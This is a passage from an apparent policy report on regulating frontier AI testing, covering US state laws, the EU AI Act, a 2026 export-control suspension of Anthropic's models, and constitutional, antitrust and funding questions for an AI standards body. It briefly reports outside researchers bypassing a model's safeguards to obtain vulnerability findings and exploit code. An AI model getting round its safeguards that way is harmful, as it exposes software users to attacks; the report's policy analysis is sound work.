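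### What the states require

States have done more to require publication than testing. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The summary must say how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer can comply without using any.

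Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A model that brought in $10 million a day would earn $1 million in less than two and a half hours, so the law relies heavily on developers' concern for their reputations.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defended this approach as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. This is a sensible first step, but California will need more people who can check them, as the report acknowledged.

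AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, regulates AI auditors. The state must open a register of them by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out an AI audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or punish employees who report misconduct. Qualified accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these duties. The law does not require developers to have an audit.

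New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much of SB 53. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025 that would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated dropped that ban. Illinois goes further than California or New York by requiring an annual audit.

| State law | Duty to publish | Duty to have an audit | Duty to have an outsider test each model before release |
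|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | No | No |
| California SB 813 | No | No, but the state will designate expert auditors | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No | No |

The Illinois audit checks only compliance, so a developer could do well in it with a framework that called for weak tests.

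A state such as California could require developers to submit models for testing, and few would want to leave its market to avoid the requirement. The state would need testers with access to classified information for some of the work. Congress could also override the requirement, as the FRONTIER Act would override some existing state rules.

### A voluntary code under a binding European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers and lets them use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations pose systemic risk, though a developer can argue otherwise. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027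 to comply for models that were already on the market.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, normally before release. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

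Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the legal duties and show the Commission that it does so in another adequate way. European product law has combined voluntary standards with binding duties in this way for decades. If a manufacturer follows an official European standard, its product is presumed lawful, and the AI Act will treat formal standards for models in the same way once they exist.

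A developer can launch a model before the Commission accepts its report, so none of this amounts to advance approval. If the Commission disagrees with the developer, it has to act after the launch. Signing the code also does not prove that a particular model is safe.

The European Commission has had strong enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and require access to the model through the developer's interface or to its source code. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

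Congress could copy this structure by banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and letting developers cite a standards body's test as evidence that they complied. A flawed test would do less damage than if the law required developers to pass it, because a developer could offer better evidence and the government could challenge a misleading pass. But an open-weight model could be on thousands of computers before the government finished its challenge.

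### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

American presidents can also use powers that Congress created for other purposes. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defence, to order developers to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The order gave no agency the power to block a release, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration found a much stronger power in the export laws.

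Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in America or working for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

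The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, as Just Security explained. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter to Anthropic cited as its authority a regulation on exports for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that it also threatened criminal charges.

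It is doubtful whether these laws covered what Anthropic was doing. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules do not treat a finished program as a release merely because an expert could reconstruct its source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the legal authority as plausible and the facts as unclear. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

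The evidence was also disputed. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody else appears to have published a full comparison.

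Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, gave most of the government's account. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he referred questions about the analysis to the federal testing centre. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter because, he said, the rules did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an unnamed official said that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The order may therefore have been less sudden than it looked.

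On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), although no statute required that approval.

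Export controls work quickly and frighten developers, but they are poorly suited to enforcing testing. They depend on who receives a model, so a developer that checked users' nationality could keep serving Americans, including dangerous ones. They might not cover open-weight models at all, because the export rules exempt much published software. Still, they give developers a reason to join the voluntary review. Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409.

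### Why developers asked for a predictable process

Fable 5 had already been through voluntary testing. Anthropic said it had spent thousands of hours before launch attacking the model's safeguards, with help from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. The testing did not protect the company, because nobody had agreed beforehand what result would justify stopping a release. Anthropic argued that if one narrow way round the safeguards were enough to stop a release, nearly every new frontier model would be halted.

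It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging such flaws. The draft scale has four criteria: how much new ability a flaw gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low for new ability, since other models could do the same things. It might score higher for ease of use, because the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the faults. The two sides could still disagree, but they would be using the same criteria.

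Anthropic also asked for "strong regulation" with rules that applied equally to all frontier developers. This was partly self-interest, since it had lost its best public model for more than two weeks while its rivals kept theirs, and it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June. But Amodei had called for mandatory testing two days before the letter arrived, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted, so the request was not simply a reaction to the shutdown.

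At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Altman said extensive safety testing was a good idea, but he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. An informal request can be harder to resist than an order, because there is no written decision for a court to review.

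Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wanted to know the rules too. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked Lutnick what evidence he had used, whether he had judged other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the notice and consultation steps in the 2018 Act.

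A law requiring pre-release tests could answer most of these questions in advance, but it would not remove the export power. TechCentral pointed out that a determined administration could still act outside Hassabis's process. Congress would therefore have to decide how much protection passing the tests gives a model. It could provide that, once a model has passed, officials may restrict it for the same danger only if they have new evidence. Without some such protection, a developer could pass every required test and still have its model suddenly restricted.

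## Constitutional and antitrust limits in the United States

Antitrust law applies to an industry standards body from its first meeting, even if its standards are voluntary. Most constitutional limits begin to matter later, when passing its tests becomes mandatory and it may be exercising government power. No federal law yet requires a frontier model to pass a test, so the best guidance comes from cases in other industries, namely coal, horse racing, brokerage, film and electrical conduit.

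### Private power and the coal cases

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can give government power to private bodies. The Supreme Court set the main limit in two cases about the coal industry.

A 1935 law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal set maximum working hours for every mine, if they agreed on those hours with the representatives of more than half the miners. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down this provision because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs.

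Congress tried again in 1937. Boards of coal producers now proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission, which set the prices.

A private body may therefore propose and assist, but an agency must make the decision. According to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*, a federal appeals court likewise said in 2023 that a private body may help an agency that stays in charge of carrying out the law, but may not make the law itself or have full discretion over regulations.

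A law that let a board of AI developers vote a rival's model off the market would resemble the one in *Carter Coal*. It would be closer to the one in *Sunshine* if the board instead sent its test results to an agency that could reach a different conclusion. The agency would need staff who could interpret the results, because otherwise it would have little choice but to accept the board's view.

Relying on licensed assessors raises the same question in a milder form. In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed the health department to rely on private actuaries who certified certain Medicaid payment rates under their profession's own standards. The same court distinguished that case in *National Horsemen's Benevolent v. Black* (2022, via Midpage), because the private role in *Rettig* was limited and technical and the agency kept stronger control. Having assessors measure how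 well a model can hack is fairly safe legally, but having them decide whether the country should accept the danger is not.

The President could not solve the problem with an executive order. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an agency may not let outsiders make its decisions unless Congress has clearly allowed it. Without such a statute, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could advise an agency but not decide for it.

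### The horseracing litigation

Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority in 2020 to replace differing state rules for thoroughbred racing. The Authority is a private non-profit corporation that writes and enforces national rules on doping and track safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Apart from FINRA, few bodies in federal law more closely resemble what Hassabis proposed.

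Owners, trainers and several states sued. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana, held the law unconstitutional because the FTC had too little control over the rules. The FTC could not review the Authority's policy judgments, as the Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* explains. If the Authority had banned a painkiller for 48 hours before a race, the FTC could not have shortened the ban to 24 hours merely because it thought that wiser.

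Within weeks, Congress passed an amendment that let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, a power modelled on the SEC's control over FINRA. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts to consider the amended rule-making system accepted it. So a private body can draft binding rules if an agency can rewrite them. FERC has less control over NERC, because it can reject a standard but not redraft it. An AI statute would be safer if it followed the SEC model.

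The courts still disagreed about enforcement. The Authority's enforcement unit collects blood and urine samples, investigates and brings charges. A trainer can be liable for a banned substance in a horse without having known about it. A trainer who contests a charge goes first to an arbitrator, then to an administrative law judge who considers the case anew, then to the FTC if it agrees to hear the case, and finally to a federal court. Suspensions and fines can remain in effect during this process, so a trainer suspended for 60 days could serve the whole suspension before the FTC had looked at the case.

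The Sixth Circuit upheld this system in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit did so in 2024. The Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rule-making provisions in July 2024 but struck down the enforcement provisions. The Supreme Court put that decision on hold in October while it considered a different case about private power.

That case was *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the telephone companies' contributions. The Supreme Court upheld the system by six votes to three, because the FCC made the final decisions and the private company was subordinate to it.

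The FCC's rules treat the company's estimates as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. An AI statute could allow similar default approval for routine changes to a standards body's tests, which would help with Hassabis's quarterly revisions. A court might be less willing to accept default approval of a new pass mark, because setting one requires a judgment about acceptable danger, whereas the company's estimates are mostly sums of expected costs.

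Three days later the Supreme Court set aside all three horseracing decisions and told the appeals courts to reconsider. The appeals courts still did not agree. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, because the FTC has "the final say" over both rules and enforcement. The judges reasoned that the FTC could control enforcement by writing rules about how the Authority must carry it out.

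On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions again. Daily Racing Form quoted the court's finding that the FTC could not "approve, disapprove, or modify the Authority's enforcement actions". The court found that it was not enough for the FTC to review penalties after the Authority had imposed them. It also rejected the comparison with FINRA, because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors and cancel its registration, while the FTC has no such powers over the Authority.

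Both readings of *Consumers' Research* are defensible. The Court approved a private body under firm agency control, which helps the horseracing Authority. But the case did not involve enforcement, as the law professor Lucinda Finley, who thinks the horseracing statute is sound, pointed out in TDN's *Q&A With Lucinda Finley*.

The dispute may well end at the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and other states asked it to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the government filed its response on 28 August. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority's role as proposing rules and assisting the FTC, which is close to what the Court allowed in *Sunshine*. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its own ruling, so the law remains in force in most of the country, though not in Louisiana or West Virginia.

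Congress can design an AI body before that question is answered. A developer based in Texas could bring its case in the Fifth Circuit, so a national testing law has to satisfy the strictest appeals court. Giving the supervising agency the three powers that the SEC has and the FTC lacks would remove several of the Fifth Circuit's objections. Doing so has little downside, because the agency would not have to use powers it didn't need.

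### When a refusal takes effect

Even FINRA, which the SEC oversees, has lost part of a case of this kind. A FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a small broker in Utah, had misused customers' money and charged excessive fees. FINRA later accused the firm of violating an order to stop and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Under FINRA's rules, the expulsion would have taken effect immediately, before the SEC reviewed it.

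In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that it was probably unconstitutional for FINRA, a private regulator, to expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Brokers generally must belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so Alpine could have gone out of business before any government official had examined its case. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed.

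The ruling was narrow and preliminary, and the majority let the proceeding continue. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped it because he thought FINRA was exercising executive power without proper supervision. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left the larger question of FINRA's enforcement powers open.

A standards body that refused a model could cause similar harm. If it failed a model on 1 March with immediate effect, and the supervising agency needed until 30 April to review the refusal, the model would be off the market for two months. If rivals released better models every four months, the developer would lose half of its model's time at the frontier to a decision that no official had made. A court might think a large company's position less serious than Alpine's, because the company could go on selling its older models. A start-up with only one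 product would have a much better claim.

Letting the developer release the model during the appeal would remove the constitutional problem but defeat the purpose of the test. Congress could instead write the delay into the statute by barring developers from releasing a covered model until the agency had cleared it. The body's report would be a recommendation with no legal effect of its own. If the body reported a failure on 1 March, the agency might have until 15 March to clear or refuse the model. The statute would keep the model off the market for those two weeks, and an official would make the decision. No court has considered this design for AI, but it avoids the problem in *Alpine*.

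Fines create a separate problem. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. Trainers are now making related claims against the horseracing Authority. An AI agency would run less legal risk if it asked a court to impose large penalties instead of imposing them itself.

### The President's control of the agency

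Putting a private body under an agency also requires someone to supervise the agency, and the Supreme Court has increasingly insisted that the President do so.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the board that Congress created to oversee auditors after Enron. The SEC could remove the board's members only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the President could remove the SEC's commissioners only for cause. By five votes to four, the Court held that these two layers of protection together left the President with too little control. It kept the board in place but let the SEC remove members at will.

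*Trump v. Slaughter* went much further. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners because their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the firings six to three. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the 1935 precedent protecting such commissioners survives only in the idea that removal limits may be valid for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

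An agency that can keep a product off the market exercises executive power, so the President could dismiss its leaders even if Congress gave them fixed terms. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Constitution's text, its history and the Court's precedents all let Congress limit the reasons for removal.

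Under the ruling, a clear line of authority runs from the President to the agency to the private body, which helps to answer the complaint that nobody accountable is in charge. But a developer worried about political favouritism can no longer rely on independent commissioners, so the legal limits on the agency's refusals matter even more.

Having the government choose most of the private body's directors would strengthen federal control, but the body could then count as part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as governmental in a free-speech case because Congress had created it to serve public purposes and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its board. If the AI body were governmental, the President, a department head or a court would have to appoint any directors who held significant federal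 power.

Some critics would apply that requirement to private bodies too. The Cato Institute argues that the horseracing Authority's directors are federal officers because they wield federal power, regardless of how Congress labels the Authority. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that directors of a private corporation can't be officers. If the agency head appointed the directors and could dismiss them at will, the risk would be lower under either view, but the companies would lose some of the control that attracts them to self-regulation.

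### Whether releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to limit speech. It matters most for open-weight models, because posting a file for anyone to download looks much like publishing.

Appeals courts have protected computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online, and the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People who would extend that protection to model weights argue similarly that researchers publish weights, study them and build on one another's work. Their opponents reply that weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or a story, and that most people download them to run the models.

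A court could accept that weights are speech and still allow a testing rule. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine's website posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. The government could similarly defend a rule about a model's ability to break into computer networks. It would have to show that the rule served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

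A national security rationale would strengthen the government's case for requiring tests. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or stop operating it in the United States. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but found it justified by Congress's concern that a foreign adversary could collect users' personal data.

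Judges have said little about whether a model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot's maker after her teenage son's suicide. Early in the case, the federal trial judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, although she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so the ruling offers only modest guidance. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether choices that a company leaves to an AI system express anyone's views.

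Developers would point to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that games are speech even though they are interactive, and that the state had to prove that the games harmed children. California's studies showed at most a correlation. If a court applied this standard to an AI law, a benchmark score with no established link to real danger would be a poor reason to keep a model off the market.

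The risk depends heavily on what the tests examine. If the government refuses a model because it helps users make a nerve agent, officials can explain the decision without objecting to anyone's opinions. Refusing a model because it gave politically biased answers would be far harder to defend. Tests of deception and persuasion fall between these cases because officials would have to judge what the model said. Testing whether a model lies about its own actions seems safer than testing whether it persuades voters.

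### The rules for advance review

If a court did treat a release as speech, the government would need special safeguards for stopping it in advance. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets them out. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, who agreed that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the system gave exhibitors too little protection. It required three safeguards:

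- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the film is unprotected.
- Any ban before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing position.
- The court must decide promptly.

The Court worried that an exhibitor would give up rather than fight a long case over one film. A frontier developer can afford lawyers, but a small group publishing an open-weight model might not be able to.

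The bills before Congress would not clearly meet these requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing, but the developer would have to go to court to challenge a final one. Anthropic's framework comes closer, because its agency might need court approval before imposing most restrictions.

The safeguards may not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city did not need them for a permit system that did not depend on what speakers planned to say. The government would argue that a test for hacking ability likewise does not depend on opinions. Developers would answer that testers judge a model by reading its output. Congress can avoid the dispute by including the safeguards anyway. For example, it could give the agency 30 days to test a model, then ten days to clear it or ask a court to extend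 the hold.

In the closest case about dangerous technical information, a federal judge in 1979 temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The case settled little because the government dropped it six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. Open-weight models present the same practical problem, since blocking a model's release achieves little once a similar model is available elsewhere.

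The First Amendment also limits a duty to publish results. California once required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this probably forced companies to give their opinions on controversial subjects. Requiring a developer to report how many attack tasks a model completed is legally safer than requiring its views on whether AI threatens democracy.

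### Why rivals cannot simply agree

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally allow companies to write technical standards together, because standards can make products safer and easier to compare. Courts are much less tolerant of agreements to sell less or launch later.

A safety motive does not solve that problem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety because Congress had already chosen competition. If three AI developers agreed to hold back their models for three months, a court might likewise refuse to consider the catastrophe they hoped to prevent. Customers who proved that the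 agreement had cost them $200 million could recover three times that amount.

A company can also use a standards body against a competitor. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved the same society whose boiler code became law across the country. Hydrolevel had invented a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer of such devices sat on the ASME committee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its chairman answered in a way that made Hydrolevel's device seem unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed the answer to customers.

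The Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, although it had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it. The Standards Authority could also be liable if an engineer on loan from one AI company told customers, in the Authority's name, that a rival's model had failed.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how companies can control a vote on a safety standard. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and an expert panel had agreed to allow it in the National Electrical Code. Makers of steel conduit packed the annual meeting with 230 new members, including employees' relatives, and defeated the proposal by 394 votes to 390. Companies may normally lobby the government together without antitrust liability, but the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to this vote, even though many governments routinely adopted the code.

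The antitrust risk grows when suppliers refuse to serve companies that lack a private certificate. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas industry association refused to approve a heater, and gas companies would not supply fuel for it. The Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer to sue. Cloud companies that jointly refused computing power to uncertified AI developers would risk a similar lawsuit. They would face less risk if each company decided independently.

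### When federal supervision gives protection

Federal supervision can displace antitrust law, but only for conduct that an agency actually supervises. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him reasons or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, so the Court let the dealer sue.

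In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring over the sale of new shares. The Supreme Court blocked the lawsuit because the SEC had authority to regulate those sales, was using that authority, and might make rules that conflicted with antitrust verdicts.

The planned Standards Authority looks more like the exchange in *Silver*. No government agency would oversee it or approve its decisions, so its members could not argue that federal regulation had replaced antitrust law. When the plan for federal backing stalled, the companies lost possible legal protection as well as political support. Hassabis's suggestion that the Frontier Labs might eventually slow development together would be especially risky under such a body.

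White House encouragement would give companies little protection from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The White House Accord mostly calls for each company to improve its own controls, which raises little antitrust concern, but it would not protect signatories that also agreed on launch dates.

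Organisations that write voluntary standards can get limited antitrust protection without a new AI law. Under a 2004 statute, an organisation that works openly and by consensus can notify the Justice Department and the FTC of its work. It then faces ordinary rather than triple damages for the activities it has disclosed, including the use of its standards for certification. The companies that take part do not get this protection.

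Companies can also use the Justice Department's business review procedure to ask whether the Department intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter is reassuring, but the Department can change its mind and others can still sue. The developers would be wise to request a review before their body begins certifying models, and to avoid discussing launch dates and prices at its meetings.

Only Congress can dependably protect a coordinated delay from antitrust liability. A statute could let the supervising agency approve a specific agreement for a limited time, after hearing from smaller competitors and publishing its reasons. The agency would then officially answer Cohere's complaint about a "cartel" before the largest companies acted.

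### Legal design checklist

Each of these features removes or weakens an argument that persuaded, or at least troubled, judges in an earlier case, but none guarantees that a testing law would survive in court.

| Feature | Legal risk it lowers | Main cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agency issues every refusal and is free to disagree with the private body | Private nondelegation | *Carter Coal*, *Sunshine Anthracite* |
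| The agency can rewrite the body's rules, enforce them itself, remove directors and withdraw recognition | Private nondelegation | The horseracing cases |
| The statute delays release while the agency decides, and the body's own penalties wait for agency review | Private enforcement | *Alpine* |
| The President can dismiss the agency's leaders, and the agency head appoints and can dismiss the body's directors | Appointment and removal of officers | *PCAOB*, *Slaughter* |
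| A court imposes large fines | The right to a jury | *Jarkesy* |
| Refusals depend on dangerous abilities, with evidence linking the test to real harm | Free speech | *Brown*, *Corley* |
| Review has a short deadline, after which the agency must clear the model or persuade a court to stop it | Restraint of speech in advance | *Freedman* |
| Public reports contain measured results and not required opinions | Compelled speech | *X Corp.* |
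| Independent experts write and interpret the tests, and no member can pack a vote | Abuse of standards against competitors | *Hydrolevel*, *Allied Tube* |
| Each company decides for itself when to release, unless a law requires a delay | Agreements to restrict supply | *Professional Engineers*, *Socony-Vacuum* |
| Congress defines any antitrust exemption, and the agency actively supervises what it covers | Antitrust suits over the body's decisions | *Silver*, *Credit Suisse* |

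## Paying for the body and keeping it independent

A standards body could meet every legal requirement and still be too lenient if the companies it tests can cut its income, hire away its staff or outvote its independent directors. Hassabis wanted industry funding but did not say how much or how the companies would pay it.

### What a year of testing might cost

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. If developers submit 20 frontier models a year and 20 engineers spend a month on each, the reviews would take 400 months of work, enough to occupy about 33 engineers full-time. The body might employ 35 engineers for this and another 25 to write new tests.

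Suppose also that testers run 500 long attempts on each model, using 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that token count. At $10 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $1,000 and all 500 would cost $500,000. Shorter tests and attacks on the model's safeguards might double the total.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
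| Reviewers | 35 engineers at $1 million | $35 million |
| Test writers | 25 engineers at $1 million | $25 million |
| Other staff | 40 people at $250,000 | $10 million |
| Computing for reviews | 20 reviews at $1 million | $20 million |
| Computing for new tests | Fixed amount | $10 million |
| Human trials and outside specialists | 20 reviews at $500,000 | $10 million |
| Secure offices and systems | Fixed amount | $10 million |
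| **Total** | | **$120 million** |

Only the engineers' pay comes from a published estimate. Still, the industry could probably afford the body easily, since a model that earns $10 million a day would bring in the full $120 million in 12 days. Engineers' pay makes up half the cost. If engineers accepted $300,000 a year, the total would fall to $78 million.

Most of the body's costs would not depend on how many models developers submitted. If they submitted 10 models instead of 20 and the body kept its staff, it would save only $15 million.

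### Dues, fees, levies and public money

If six members shared the $120 million equally, each would pay $20 million in dues. If one left in protest at a refusal, the body would lose enough money to pay 20 engineers. Dues based on revenue would give the largest company the most power to threaten the body, though they might seem fairer. FINRA can rely on its members' money partly because most brokers cannot legally leave. Companies could leave an AI body during the voluntary stage, so the experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations proposed multi-year agreements that tie funding to model access. A company could then not quietly withdraw either one.

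A fee for each review, like the one British film distributors pay, would have to average $6 million to cover the body's budget. If developers submitted only ten models, the body would collect $60 million and spend $105 million. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep developers happy while submission was voluntary. A flat fee would also be trivial for Google but perhaps unaffordable for a small group releasing an open-weight model.

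A levy set by law avoids much of this trouble. Thomas proposes charging the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If they supplied $200 billion of AI computing a year, a levy of 0.06 per cent would raise $120 million. The statute would set a minimum rate to prevent anyone from underfunding the body and a maximum rate to limit its growth. The levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American infrastructure.

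Some computing providers, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop models. A levy would still weaken their influence, because they could not withhold payment after a bad result. The law would have to count computing that a company supplies to itself, or a developer with its own data centres could escape most of the charge.

Congress used this method in 2002, when it funded the new accounting oversight board mainly by charging listed companies in proportion to their market value. As a result, most of the board's money does not come from the audit firms it inspects.

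Public funding would free the body from financial dependence on the companies but expose it to political pressure from Congress and the White House. It could lose its funding because it made an unpopular decision to refuse approval for a model, or because legislators failed to agree on a budget.

### How credit ratings became compulsory

Experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations likened a system in which AI companies pay their own evaluators to the credit rating business before the 2008 financial crisis. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. For much of the twentieth century, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Around 1970, the main agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated.

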